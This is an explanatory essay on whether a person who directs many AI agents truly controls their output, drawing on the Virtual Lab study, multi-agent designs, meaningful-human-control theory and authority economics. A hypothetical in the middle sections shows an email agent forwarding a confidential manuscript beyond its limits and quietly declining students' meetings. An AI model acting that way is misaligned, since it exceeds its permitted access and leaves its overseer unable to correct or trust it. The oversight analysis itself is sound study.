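# Whether a human who directs several AI models exercises meaningful control

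## What the human does in a system of several AI models

A multi-model system is a group of AI models, or several copies of one model, that exchange work and jointly produce a result. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to the text they receive. In many such systems the models act as agents, meaning they take steps towards a goal using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. The director is the person who sets the group's task and may correct, approve or stop its work.

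A person who directs several AI models may write very little of what the system produces. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an engineer at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, who asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which are helper agents that work under a lead. They wrote code, tested it and checked one another's work for eight days straight. The prototype starts up on a laptop, stores files, and comes with drivers, an installer and a login screen. The engineer was a low-volume director, meaning someone whose own words and choices make up a very small share of the process. People disagree about whether such a person still makes the decisions that matter. They disagree partly about the facts of what directors do and what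 difference it makes, and partly about the word "control", which people use for at least three things.

### The Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab is a smaller system with a fuller public account of who did what. Kyle Swanson, a graduate student at Stanford University, led the study with James Zou of Stanford and John Pak of the research institute Chan Zuckerberg Biohub San Francisco, and it appeared in *Nature* in July 2025. According to Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), a human researcher gives a scientific problem to an agent that acts as principal investigator, the head of the laboratory. That agent works out what expertise the project needs and creates the other agents, which for this study were an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Every project also has a critic agent, which looks for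 flaws in the others' proposals. The agents meet as a group or one to one with the lead agent. Each meeting takes seconds or minutes, and the software keeps a transcript.

The agents' task was to find proteins that bind to the spike protein of new variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Their most noted decision was to work with nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, instead of whole antibodies. They said that smaller molecules are easier to model on a computer, which allows more confidence in the designs. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* gives the research question as designing antibodies or nanobodies. If the researchers put the question to the agents in those words, the agents chose between two options that a human had written, which would make the decision less bold.

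The humans set the agenda for the project as a whole. They posed the question and told the agents to avoid ideas too costly or outlandish to test in a physical laboratory. The accounts are less clear about who set the agendas for individual meetings. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, credit the lead agent, but they also warn that the quality of the output depends heavily on how the agendas are formulated, and compare formulating them to designing an experiment. An outside review of the preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, describes a person prompting the system from one stage to the next, which gives that person some influence over the agenda even if an agent drafts the text.

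The agents selected the scientific software. They also wrote most of the code, Swanson said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*. Their method introduced mutations into four known nanobodies. ESM, a language model for proteins, estimated how plausible each mutation was in evolutionary terms. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the altered nanobody would fit against the part of the spike that attaches to human cells, and Rosetta refined the structure and estimated the binding energy. A weighted score combining the three tools' results guided the choice of candidates. Repeating this process produced 92 designs.

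Pak's laboratory then made and tested them. Bacteria produced more than 90% of them as soluble protein, a sign that the mutations had not ruined the molecules. Two mutants stood out, one of the nanobody Nb21 and one of Ty1. The Nb21 mutant bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original Wuhan strain. The Ty1 mutant bound to JN.1, which the original Ty1 did not. Binding is an early step, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues note that someone still has to test whether the molecules neutralise the virus, how they behave in a body and whether they are safe.

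Biohub says the researchers contributed about 1% of the words in all these conversations. Stanford reports a different quantity, Zou's estimate that he or his lab members intervene about 1% of the time. Neither figure counts decisions. The outside review lists several things the humans did that take few words. They ran meetings in parallel and selected the best outputs, corrected errors (some as basic as reading and writing files), and moved the work from ESM to AlphaFold to Rosetta. The reviewers also could not tell how many of the agents' words were useful, and they found no comparison with a simpler set-up, such as a single chatbot with the same prompts. The 1% alone is therefore weak evidence about who decided what, in either direction.

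### How several models share the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements of agents by who can send messages to whom. In an independent arrangement, the agents work separately and a final step merges their answers by majority vote, by a synthesis that gives some answers more weight, or, in the version the paper tested, by concatenating them without comparison. In a centralized arrangement, a lead model called the "orchestrator" assigns work to helpers and collects the results, and the helpers do not communicate with one another. In a decentralized arrangement, every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds until they agree. A hybrid arrangement keeps the lead model but allows some direct contact between helpers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the hybrid as one in which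 the top level sets the strategy and the agents below are free to choose how to carry it out.

A lead model has an advantage in large teams because it needs fewer lines of communication. With *n* helpers, a lead model needs *n* lines, while a debate in which everyone hears everyone needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For 1,000 helpers, that is 1,000 lines compared with 499,500.

The lead model has a good deal of discretion. According to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, the lead splits the request into intermediate goals, assigns them to helpers, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, revise the plan or stop. The design may also allow it to overrule a helper. A director who starts such a system gives the lead these managerial powers until the run ends or the director next steps in.

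The lead is often also the only model the person talks to. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) uses the centralized design in its customer-service experiments because a conversation needs a single point of contact. The lead model drafts the messages to the customer and sends instructions to a second agent that works with the database, and it may consult an adviser model first. Information exchanged between the models reaches the customer only through the lead.

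Criticism can fit into any of these arrangements. One agent was the critic in the Virtual Lab, while every agent does some of the criticism in a debate. Zou told Biohub that the critic was "quite essential" and reduced hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. Kim, Kwon and colleagues report that teams of agents without special roles had redundant debates and often failed to settle on a plan.

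Whoever chooses how the models are arranged can change the result substantially without changing the prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same prompts and tools and matched computing budgets. Compared with a single agent, a centralized team did 80.8% better on financial analysis, where the work divides easily, while an independent team did 70% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the last. They also estimated how much coordination failures multiply errors in the record of a run, and got factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a lead model that checks their outputs. However, teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the larger factors describe extra work more than wrong answers. The tested models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures will have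 changed.

Any of these systems may use different models or copies of one model. The Virtual Lab's immunologist and critic were roles that a language model played, not separately trained experts. Mediasat describes a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents that took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Other systems mix models, often to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports two such setups from Anthropic. In the first, the cheaper Sonnet 5 does the work and consults the stronger Fable 5 about once per task. On a programming test, this gave about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance at 63% of the cost. In the second, Fable 5 plans the work and Sonnet 5 workers carry it out. On a web-research test, this gave 96% of the performance at 46% of the cost.

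Copies of one model share their training, so they very likely share many blind spots. If five copies vote the same way, or a copy acting as critic finds no fault, this gives the human director weaker evidence than the same verdict from models that different companies trained on different data.

### What a director can do

Before a run, the director sets the task and its limits, and often chooses the models and the procedure, including whether to use a lead model or a debate, whether to include a critic, and whether to make one attempt or several in parallel. Zou's team also supplied the tools, and built in access to software when the agents asked for it. A director who leaves all this at the default settings has also made a choice in a sense, but only a weak one if they didn't know there were other options.

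During the run, a director can approve or refuse the agents' actions. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in these systems, describes agents that ask for confirmation before a high-risk or irreversible action, and users who review, edit or approve what the agents produce. A director can also redirect the work, stop it, or choose among options, as the Virtual Lab's researchers did with the results of parallel meetings. If the system keeps records, the director can inspect the work at any point. The Virtual Lab's transcripts are in ordinary English, which is one reason Pak gives for calling the process the opposite of a "black box".

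*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) connects these actions to an older list. The automation theorist Thomas Sheridan divided a human supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning for the next time. The more autonomous the machine, the less a supervisor can monitor it without defeating the purpose of the automation, so the supervisor's useful work moves to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. A low-volume director, who writes few words and most of them at the start, is roughly the end point of this shift.

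AI companies tend to describe the division of labour more simply. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, humans set the strategy and Claude executes the work. But in the Virtual Lab, the agents chose nanobodies and designed the method, which most people would call strategy, and a human did some of the execution by fixing how a program read its files.

### Three meanings of control

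Saying that a director controls a system may mean that the director has the right to make the final decision. Economists call this formal authority and contrast it with real authority, the effective power over what happens. Control may also mean influence, so that the outcome would have been different if the director had acted differently. Or it may mean responsibility, so that the director must answer for the outcome, morally and perhaps in court. The law has its own tests of whether a human was really involved.

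In the Virtual Lab, the researchers had the right to decide everything, and could have rejected nanobodies, dismissed the critic agent or switched the system off. But their influence was uneven. It was complete over the choice of problem, considerable over which outputs went forward, and apparently slight over the choice of molecule once the agents had the brief. A word count is, at best, evidence only of this influence. The researchers are wholly responsible for the published findings, since they put their names to the paper and a language model cannot be held accountable.

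### Meaningful human control

The most developed attempt to tie influence to responsibility is the idea of "meaningful human control", which came out of a dispute in the 2010s among states and campaigners over autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. Critics objected that such machines could not tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionate force. Some held that no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies, however well it performed. Others feared that nobody would be responsible after a war crime or a fatal accident. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the organisation Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on these weapons. Most parties like the idea, but Liu and Xu find that it still has no definition that everyone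 accepts.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue on philosophical grounds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who only presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information or options to control anything that matters. Even a person who contributes substantially to causing an outcome does not have meaningful control if they cannot understand what the system can do.

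Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot, fails the first requirement. A victim of brainwashing may respond well enough to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process through which people act, and they apply both requirements to the whole system, including the people in it.

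Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. The definition uses conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let R be a person's reason for having the system do X. The system tracks R if, over a good range of circumstances, it would do X if R held and would not do X if R were absent. It must also respond to the relevant facts around it, because a person's reasons usually depend on them. A run of good results does not establish tracking. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without fail, but it was detecting the snow behind the wolves and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A group of agents might likewise deliver what the director wanted for reasons unrelated to the director's wanting it.

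The tracing condition requires that outcomes can be traced back to at least one person, among those who design, deploy or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver could not respond to reasons at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. The person therefore need not be active at the critical moment, but one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon for which nobody meets the condition, because the programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

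A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a shop's director has a group of AI agents settle refund claims. When she relaxes the policy on faulty goods, refunds for them rise, and when she tightens it they fall, so the system tracks her reasons. But tracing fails, because the engineers who built the system know its fraud check is weak and assume she is watching for fraud, while she knows she answers for the refunds but believes the check is sound. Now suppose instead that she understands the system thoroughly and accepts the blame for whatever it does, but has it pay one claim in ten at random to clear a backlog. Tracing then holds, but tracking fails because neither the details of a claim nor her view of it affects whether the customer gets the money.

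Under this account, a system can qualify by tracking the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if it does not follow the person operating it. This matters for low-volume directors, because a system of several models could be under meaningful human control but not under its director's control. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gains the advantage she wanted, satisfies both conditions.

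Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange the reasons behind an act by their distance from it. A driver who steers right may intend to steer right, to leave the motorway, to get home, to be in bed early and to do well at work the next day. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, close to the act and concerned with little else. The plan to get home safely is a broader, distal reason, and values, laws and social norms are more distal still. Distance depends on the order of the reasons, not on elapsed time, so someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars round a crater acts on a proximal reason even though the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

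A person can have distal reasons, such as a plan to be somewhere by a certain time, without proximal ones, such as intentions about route or speed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a train passenger. The engineer who asked for an operating system was in much the same position. He wanted it to boot, and presumably had no view on most of the code the agents wrote.

A machine can respond to a person's proximal reasons without responding to their distal ones. In 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry that its sensors did not recognise, and the driver died. The car did respond to his proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive alive. The car did not detect the lorry or recognise that he was in no position to take over, so it did not slow down and pull in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat this as a failure to track distal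 reasons. Tracing was also doubtful, because the driver may not have been properly trained for this kind of shared driving, and the name "autopilot" may have led him to overestimate what the car could do.

With agents, the same failure can build up even when each step is reasonable. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. The agent has a sound local reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar person or a marginal topic, and she could have read any one of the refusals and approved it. But over a week, most of the refusals go to her students, who tend to write at short notice, even though supervising students is one of her firmest commitments.

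## The case that the director decides

The case for low-volume directors starts by separating how much a person writes from how much that person settles.

### Few but decisive choices

Suppose a group of agents draws up 1,024 plans for a city's bus network, and a transport planner has to pick one. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough, however long the plans are, because each answer can halve the number of plans remaining. In general, picking one of *N* options takes log₂ *N* yes-or-no answers, or bits, so a million plans would need about twenty. The planner can therefore determine which network the city gets while writing almost nothing.

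In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated all intelligence as choosing well from a set of possibilities. He argued that a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can produce any number of new ideas, so the rare ability is picking out the good ones. He also saw that a person can choose the thing that will do the choosing. For example, a gardener picks a sieve of the right mesh, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. Ashby also imagines that he needs a plumber and chooses Green over Brown, which is a choice of one bit. That choice determines a 15.6-bit choice by his secretary, who picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000.

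Ashby treats the directors of a large firm the same way when they appoint a personnel manager to select the staff. But the personnel manager has far more freedom than the secretary, who has nothing left to decide once Ashby has said "Green", because only one number is right. The firm's directors may never learn the names of the people their manager hires. Someone who directs AI agents can be in either position. An instruction to convert 3,000 files from one format to another leaves the agents about as much freedom as the secretary had. An instruction to find a protein that binds to a virus leaves them more like the personnel manager, and the agents in the Virtual Lab used that freedom to choose nanobodies. In cases like that, the director starts the selection with a few bits of information and the agents do most of it.

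The argument from ten answers also holds only if the planner understands how the plans differ. Ten coin tosses would also pick one plan out of 1,024. The planner's answers are decisions because she knows, for example, that "yes" to one question means fewer buses at night and more at rush hour, and she cares which. If the questions are about software settings whose effects she cannot foresee, her answers still pick out a plan, but they don't reflect her views about buses. The plans must also differ on the points that matter to her. If all 1,024 close the route to the hospital, she has no say over that route unless she can reject the whole set and ask for something else.

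*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) takes a similar view of authorship. Cao's test is whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, which requires that the person be able to turn it in a direction the system did not offer. A person may enter many prompts, regenerate the result repeatedly and make the final selection, yet stay within a range of possibilities that the system set in advance. Someone who leaves most of the execution to AI may still decide the theme, the structure and the standards for judging the work. For Cao, the initial idea, the amount of manual work and the final selection do not settle who the author is.

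*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a manuscript drafted by AI agents, includes its director's account of working this way. The manuscript argues that the transformer, the design behind most language models, owes its dominance to an accident of hardware. The director alone set the thesis, wrote the table of contents before any drafting began, and accepted or rejected every section. The director sent sections back if they drifted from the intended argument, even when they were consistent and their references were sound. If the account is accurate, the director, unlike the bus planner, had a standard for judging the agents' work before they produced any.

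A record of this kind of control would have to be separate from a record of who wrote the words, as *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) recommends. Its scale for control runs from C0, where a human controls everything, to C4, where a largely automated process generates, revises and evaluates the text. The manuscript's author could claim C2, which covers guidance through constraints, corrections and selection. A person who lightly edits or approves a finished draft would be at C3, even if both people typed the same number of words. The scale therefore doesn't help low-volume directors as a group, because it would class some of them as guiding the work and others as approving it.

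### Supervisors and managers

People directed work they did not do themselves long before language models existed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes supervisory control, in which one or more people set the initial conditions for a process, monitor it and adjust it from time to time, while a computer controls it continuously. Examples include nuclear power plants and modern aircraft. Sheridan and Hennessy compare the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff who stands between the operator and the machinery.

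Sheridan's five functions apply easily to AI agents. Planning, monitoring, intervening and learning change little, and teaching becomes writing the prompt and configuring the agents. A version of the list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis may be the hardest part with a large team of agents, since a test failure on Thursday can result from something one agent misunderstood on Monday.

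On this view, the share of the work the human did does not settle whether the human was in control. A power station operator can control the station even though a computer makes nearly all the adjustments to the valves. But the operator has gauges and knows what they should read. Baum and colleagues point out that Sheridan's framework was developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth, meaning a fact against which someone can check the machine. A legal argument or a research plan has nothing equivalent to a gauge. Sheridan and Hennessy themselves warned that supervisory control depends on the supervisor's decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them, and they called their profession a beginner at designing systems that a person "nominally directs and oversees".

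Management theory describes much the same pattern. In Peter Drucker's 1954 account, as Baum and colleagues summarise it, a manager who delegates a complex task sets the goals and constraints beforehand, leaves the subordinate alone during the work, and assesses the results afterwards. Few people would say that doing the work puts the subordinate in charge of the department.

Science has a comparable custom. Hurshman and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship without writing*, observe that senior authors may guide a research project, determine its scope and vouch for its integrity without writing a word of the paper. They argue that, under certain conditions, a person who has a language model draft a whole paper is in a similar position. They conclude that either this is legitimate authorship or the present criteria need fundamental revision. A sceptic can accept that conclusion and choose to revise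 the criteria. Anyone who doubts that an absent laboratory head deserves authorship will also doubt that someone who directs a language model does.

Baum and colleagues draw on the delegation tradition for their own theory, but they also say where that tradition fails. Drucker's manager can leave a subordinate alone because the subordinate already knows much of what the manager wants from professional training, the organisation's unwritten habits, and conversation. The manager can also ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters, and correct a misreading. An AI agent lacks this background, and talking to it may not change how it is disposed to act. Baum and colleagues conclude that the director has to spell out in advance much of what a human colleague would pick up.

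This claim is probably a little too strong for language models. Their training text contains plenty about what supervisors owe their students and what counts as a confidential document, so an agent starts with some general knowledge of both. But it won't know that this supervisor would rather miss a deadline than cancel on a student unless somebody has told it. A new employee would learn that within weeks by watching her.

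Economists also study delegation, and they assume that a subordinate has their own interests, which the employer must use incentives to align with its own. Baum and colleagues drop that assumption but keep the economists' other tools, such as limits on what the subordinate may do and duties to report. They are concerned that an agent may have picked up dispositions that differ from what the director set out, which a bonus will not correct.

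### Nyholm on who is responsible

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) argues that people who use automated cars and military robots remain responsible for what the machines do. Other philosophers had worried about "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine does harm and no human is responsible because no human could predict or control it. Nyholm thinks they misdescribed the machines. An automated car pursues goals in response to its surroundings and within traffic rules, so it has a fairly sophisticated kind of agency. But people choose its destination and can stop it, take over or rewrite its software. He calls this kind of agency "supervised and deferential".

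Nyholm explains the difference with the example of a small child. If the child plays with its toys while a parent watches, the child is acting on its own. If the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and checks that it does the job properly, they are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the child may hold the gun and do most of the work while the adult supervises, ready to give orders if necessary. Nobody would hesitate to hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks a commander who sets a military robot's goals, and will stop using it if it fails to serve them, is in the adult's position. Unpredictability alone does not excuse the commander, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does.

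The parallel with a director and a group of agents is close, since she sets the goal and can stop the run while the agents do nearly all the work. But one step in the argument has become less obvious since 2017, when Nyholm could say that a car was unable to discuss the reasons for and against its actions. A language model can give such reasons, and it often changes course when a person objects. It still can't answer for its conduct as an adult can, but the comparison with a small child fits it less well than it fits a car.

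The bank robbery shows that a person can be responsible for work that somebody else does, but not that the adult made the decisions. The adult would be just as guilty if the child had picked the cashier, the moment and the words. Nyholm also limits his argument to machines that people can control, at least indirectly, and can update or stop. He accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost that control. Because his argument assumes some control, it gives someone who doubts that a director has it no reason to change their mind.

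It may also be unclear which human is in charge. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that different people may meet different criteria. The passenger in an automated car chooses the grocery shop, while the manufacturer determines how the car gets there, and the two are not really working together. If the car crashes, it is unclear how to divide the responsibility between them, even when everyone involved has been identified. Nyholm acknowledges such cases but does not resolve them.

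The director's control is harder to establish when a system has several models. One company may have trained the models, another may have written the software that coordinates them, and the director may have supplied only the goal. She can stop the run, and it follows her preferences, but she is probably not the person who understands it best. If the run lasts for days, she may not be watching it either.

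### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues offer the fullest account of how a person could direct agents without following everything they do. It centres on the Secretary Agent, the assistant most of whose refusals went to its director's own students. The agent sorts her messages, drafts replies, arranges and declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. At thirty an hour, a forty-hour week brings 1,200 items, and thinking about each for one minute would take her twenty hours. That is half her working week, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant. Two seconds per item would be too little time to review anything.

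She could also review the overall pattern once a month. This keeps the agent useful, but the check is coarse and often late. By the time she looks, the agent may have forwarded an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, each with a good reason to see it. Confidential work would then be circulating far more widely than the institution's rules allow, and she couldn't call it back.

Baum and colleagues therefore put much of the control before the run. The director writes a normative agenda, which is a documented set of rules, limits, values and conditions for calling her in. They expect it to contain four kinds of content:

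- purposes, such as keeping her correspondence up to date, with an order of priority for when purposes conflict
- limits on what the agent may do, such as which documents it may send and to whom
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as her commitment to supervising students
- triggers for handing a matter back to her, such as an unfamiliar kind of request, high stakes, or a drift in the pattern of its decisions

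In terms of meaningful human control, the agenda is a way to make the agent track her distal reasons. Baum and colleagues, following Veluwenkamp (2022), add that these should be reasons she actually has, whether or not they motivate her that day. Many come from her roles. She owes her students supervision because she is their supervisor, and her institution confidentiality because she works there. Her roles determine much of the agenda before she writes anything, but they can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to a funder.

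Such an agenda can't be a complete list of rules, because the reasons in it have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, the agent may turn down unsolicited media requests, but perhaps not when the journalist is an old collaborator. So the director has to keep revising the agenda. In the specification phase, she writes down what she can, perhaps with tools that test a draft on simulated cases. In the action phase, the agent works, and three kinds of mechanism keep it to the agenda: training that makes it responsive to the agenda's reasons, built-in restrictions such as limits on its tools, and external barriers or monitors that can halt it. In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with what she wrote.

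The director often learns something about her own views from inspection. After reviewing a week of refusals, she may realize that she took the priority of students for granted and never wrote it down. She may also find cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked. Inspection also gives the people affected a chance to object. She then revises the agenda, and the cycle begins again. Some rounds take a single session, and others cover months of work.

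This gives directors who write little a better argument than the one based on ten answers. A two-page agenda can govern 1,200 decisions a week, so a director can write a tiny share of the words and still set the terms for every decision. However, Baum and colleagues stress that she must regularly read the record and revise the agenda in response, and that a person without the time and support to do so will fail even if the technology is sound. Someone who only types a goal and returns for the result is not doing the work they describe.

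They also restrict their account to a single director who supervises one or more agents, and leave out systems in which agents negotiate with one another. That excludes the debates in which models argue to reach a plan. It may also exclude many teams under a lead model, because the account leaves aside how responsibility passes through the agents' interactions. To extend the account to such a team, someone would have to show that the agenda stays intact when the lead model divides the task and writes new instructions for its helpers.

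### When the agenda fails

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the cycle can break down. The examples in the table apply them to the Secretary Agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Whose failure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits or misstates something that the director's role requires | She never writes that students come before journalists | The director's |
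| Translation | The system cannot put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The software turns "protect supervision" into a fixed list of names, and new students are not on it | The provider's |
| Compliance | The agent does not keep to the agenda during the run | It forwards a manuscript that the agenda told it to withhold | The provider's |
| Inspection | Nobody reads what the agent did against the agenda | A month of refusals goes unread | The director's, or the provider's if the records are unreadable |

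The list helps identify who should fix each failure. It also shows why the agenda is limited as evidence of control. In a failure of translation or compliance, the director has set sensible terms and something else happens anyway. The agenda shows what she wanted, but whether she gets it depends on the agents and the software around them, and she may not be able to change either.

### Answering for the result

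Suppose that nothing in the table went wrong. The agenda was sound and she inspected the records, but a confidential draft still got out through an interaction nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea from earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. It is strict because, like liability for some criminal offences, it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

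The director is answerable to the collaborator whose draft leaked, so she owes them an explanation, but she is not necessarily to blame. She may be able to justify what happened by showing that the agenda was right and the agent acted properly under it. Or she may have an excuse, such as a gap in the agenda that she could not reasonably have known about. If she has neither, she may deserve blame.

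The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that nobody can be answerable for a harm without an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that an unforeseeable harm leaves no such opportunity. Kiener replies that the opportunity may come earlier, because a person who can take precautions against a type of harm can already respond to the reasons for avoiding it, even if she can't foresee the particular instance. The director takes such precautions by writing and revising the agenda.

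This also suggests a reply to de Jong's worry about several humans with different roles. Baum and colleagues deny that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided among people, so the director and the company that provides the agent can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The practical question of whom to ask first remains, and Baum and colleagues do not claim to settle who should pay compensation.

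None of this shows that the director controls the outcome. Strict answerability covers harms she could neither foresee nor prevent, so having to answer for a harm is not evidence that she decided it. Baum and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that sustained delegation to a fast-moving agent is "precisely the renunciation of such control", meaning control over the particular message that did the damage. Their argument does support the claim that she had a chance to shape the conditions under which the agent acted. That is real influence, but it applies to a whole class of outcomes, and its strength depends on how good the agenda is and how closely the agents follow it.

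Authorship is a simple example. A mathematical scientist worked with the model GPT-5.6 Pro on *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text. The scientist holds that a broad contribution from AI does not make the AI an author, and accepts accountability for the paper's claims, sources and errors, and for the decision to publish. This seems right, and it would be just as right if the model had supplied every idea in the paper.

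The agenda could also become a formality. Baum and colleagues accept that a director can produce agendas, inspection records and revision histories that satisfy a regulator but change nothing about what the agents do. They reply that their account makes this illusion of control easier to detect, though it does not prevent it. A real agenda gives reasons and allows for exceptions, unlike a flat list of rules. Real inspection goes beyond keeping logs and compares the agent's conduct over time with the agenda. They add that the director remains answerable whether or not she went through the procedures. This may discourage pretence, but it can't help anyone detect it, because a director who only pretends to oversee the agents is just as answerable as one who oversees them properly.

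Baum and colleagues require that the agent's behaviour change when the agenda changes, which suggests a better check. The director could reverse one of her priorities and see whether the next week's decisions change. Baum and colleagues read the record of deployed agents as suggesting that present systems do not meet their conditions, and they recommend delaying deployment for high-risk uses until the systems do.

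## The case that the director only appears to decide

The argument that the director only appears to decide draws heavily on older work about firms, referendums and committees. In all three, someone other than the person entitled to decide often determines the outcome, and this can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

### Approving what others have found

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic theory of the gap between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. A principal, the boss, has a subordinate look into possible projects and recommend one. At first the projects look alike to both of them, and some are bad enough that choosing blind would be worse than doing nothing. Both then investigate. The principal succeeds with probability *E*, learning the value of every project, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate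 succeeds with probability *e*.

The principal can always overrule the subordinate. Her own enquiries succeed with probability *E*, and his with probability *e*. If hers succeed, she really decides, and picks the project she likes best. If only his succeed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, he really decides. He recommends the project he likes best, and she approves it because she expects to gain something from it and might do far worse by picking another at random. If neither succeeds, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), there is no project.

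Suppose a director takes the principal's place and a group of AI models takes the subordinate's. She has a 5% chance of working out for herself which option is best, and the models have a 90% chance. She then really decides in 5% of cases. The models decide in 0.95 × 0.9 of them, or 85.5%, and in the remaining 9.5% nobody chooses. She approves every project that goes ahead, so a list of her approvals would not show which projects she understood. If she studied harder and doubled her chance to 10%, the models would still decide 81% of cases. She would need a chance of about 47% to decide as often as they do.

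The director may still be well served. In the theory, α measures how well the two parties' aims match. It is the share of the best possible profit that the principal can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. If *B* is the profit from the principal's own favourite, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, before subtracting the cost of her enquiries. If *B* is 100, the director expects 90.5 with a perfect match (α = 1) and about 48 at α = 0.5. Even at α = 0.2 she expects about 22, compared with 5 without the models.

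But people can be well served by decisions they did not make, as patients are by a good surgeon. Whether the director has any control over the 85.5% depends on why the aims match. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, though they mention that a principal might raise it by training subordinates or restricting what they may do. A director who writes a normative agenda is trying to raise α, and if she succeeds, the models' choices carry out something she decided earlier. If the aims match only because the models' developer happened to train them towards the same things, she benefits by luck and does not control those choices.

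The theory also explains why a sensible director might check very little. The gain from a small increase in *E* is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With *e* at 0.9 and *B* at 100, that comes to 55 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 1. The more capable the models and the closer their aims to hers, the less she gains by checking. The principal in the theory knows α, but a director of AI agents has to estimate it, mainly from work she has little reason to check. If her initial estimate is too high, she may never check closely enough to correct it.

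*E* also falls when a superior has many subordinates, because she has less attention for each, or when she is in a hurry. A hurried superior makes only a cursory investigation, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve what they are given if they become involved only once the documents arrive. Someone who starts a thousand agents on Monday and needs the result on Tuesday is both overloaded and hurried. She could let the agents act first and review the work afterwards, but if the work is hard to undo, she will let the smaller mistakes stand.

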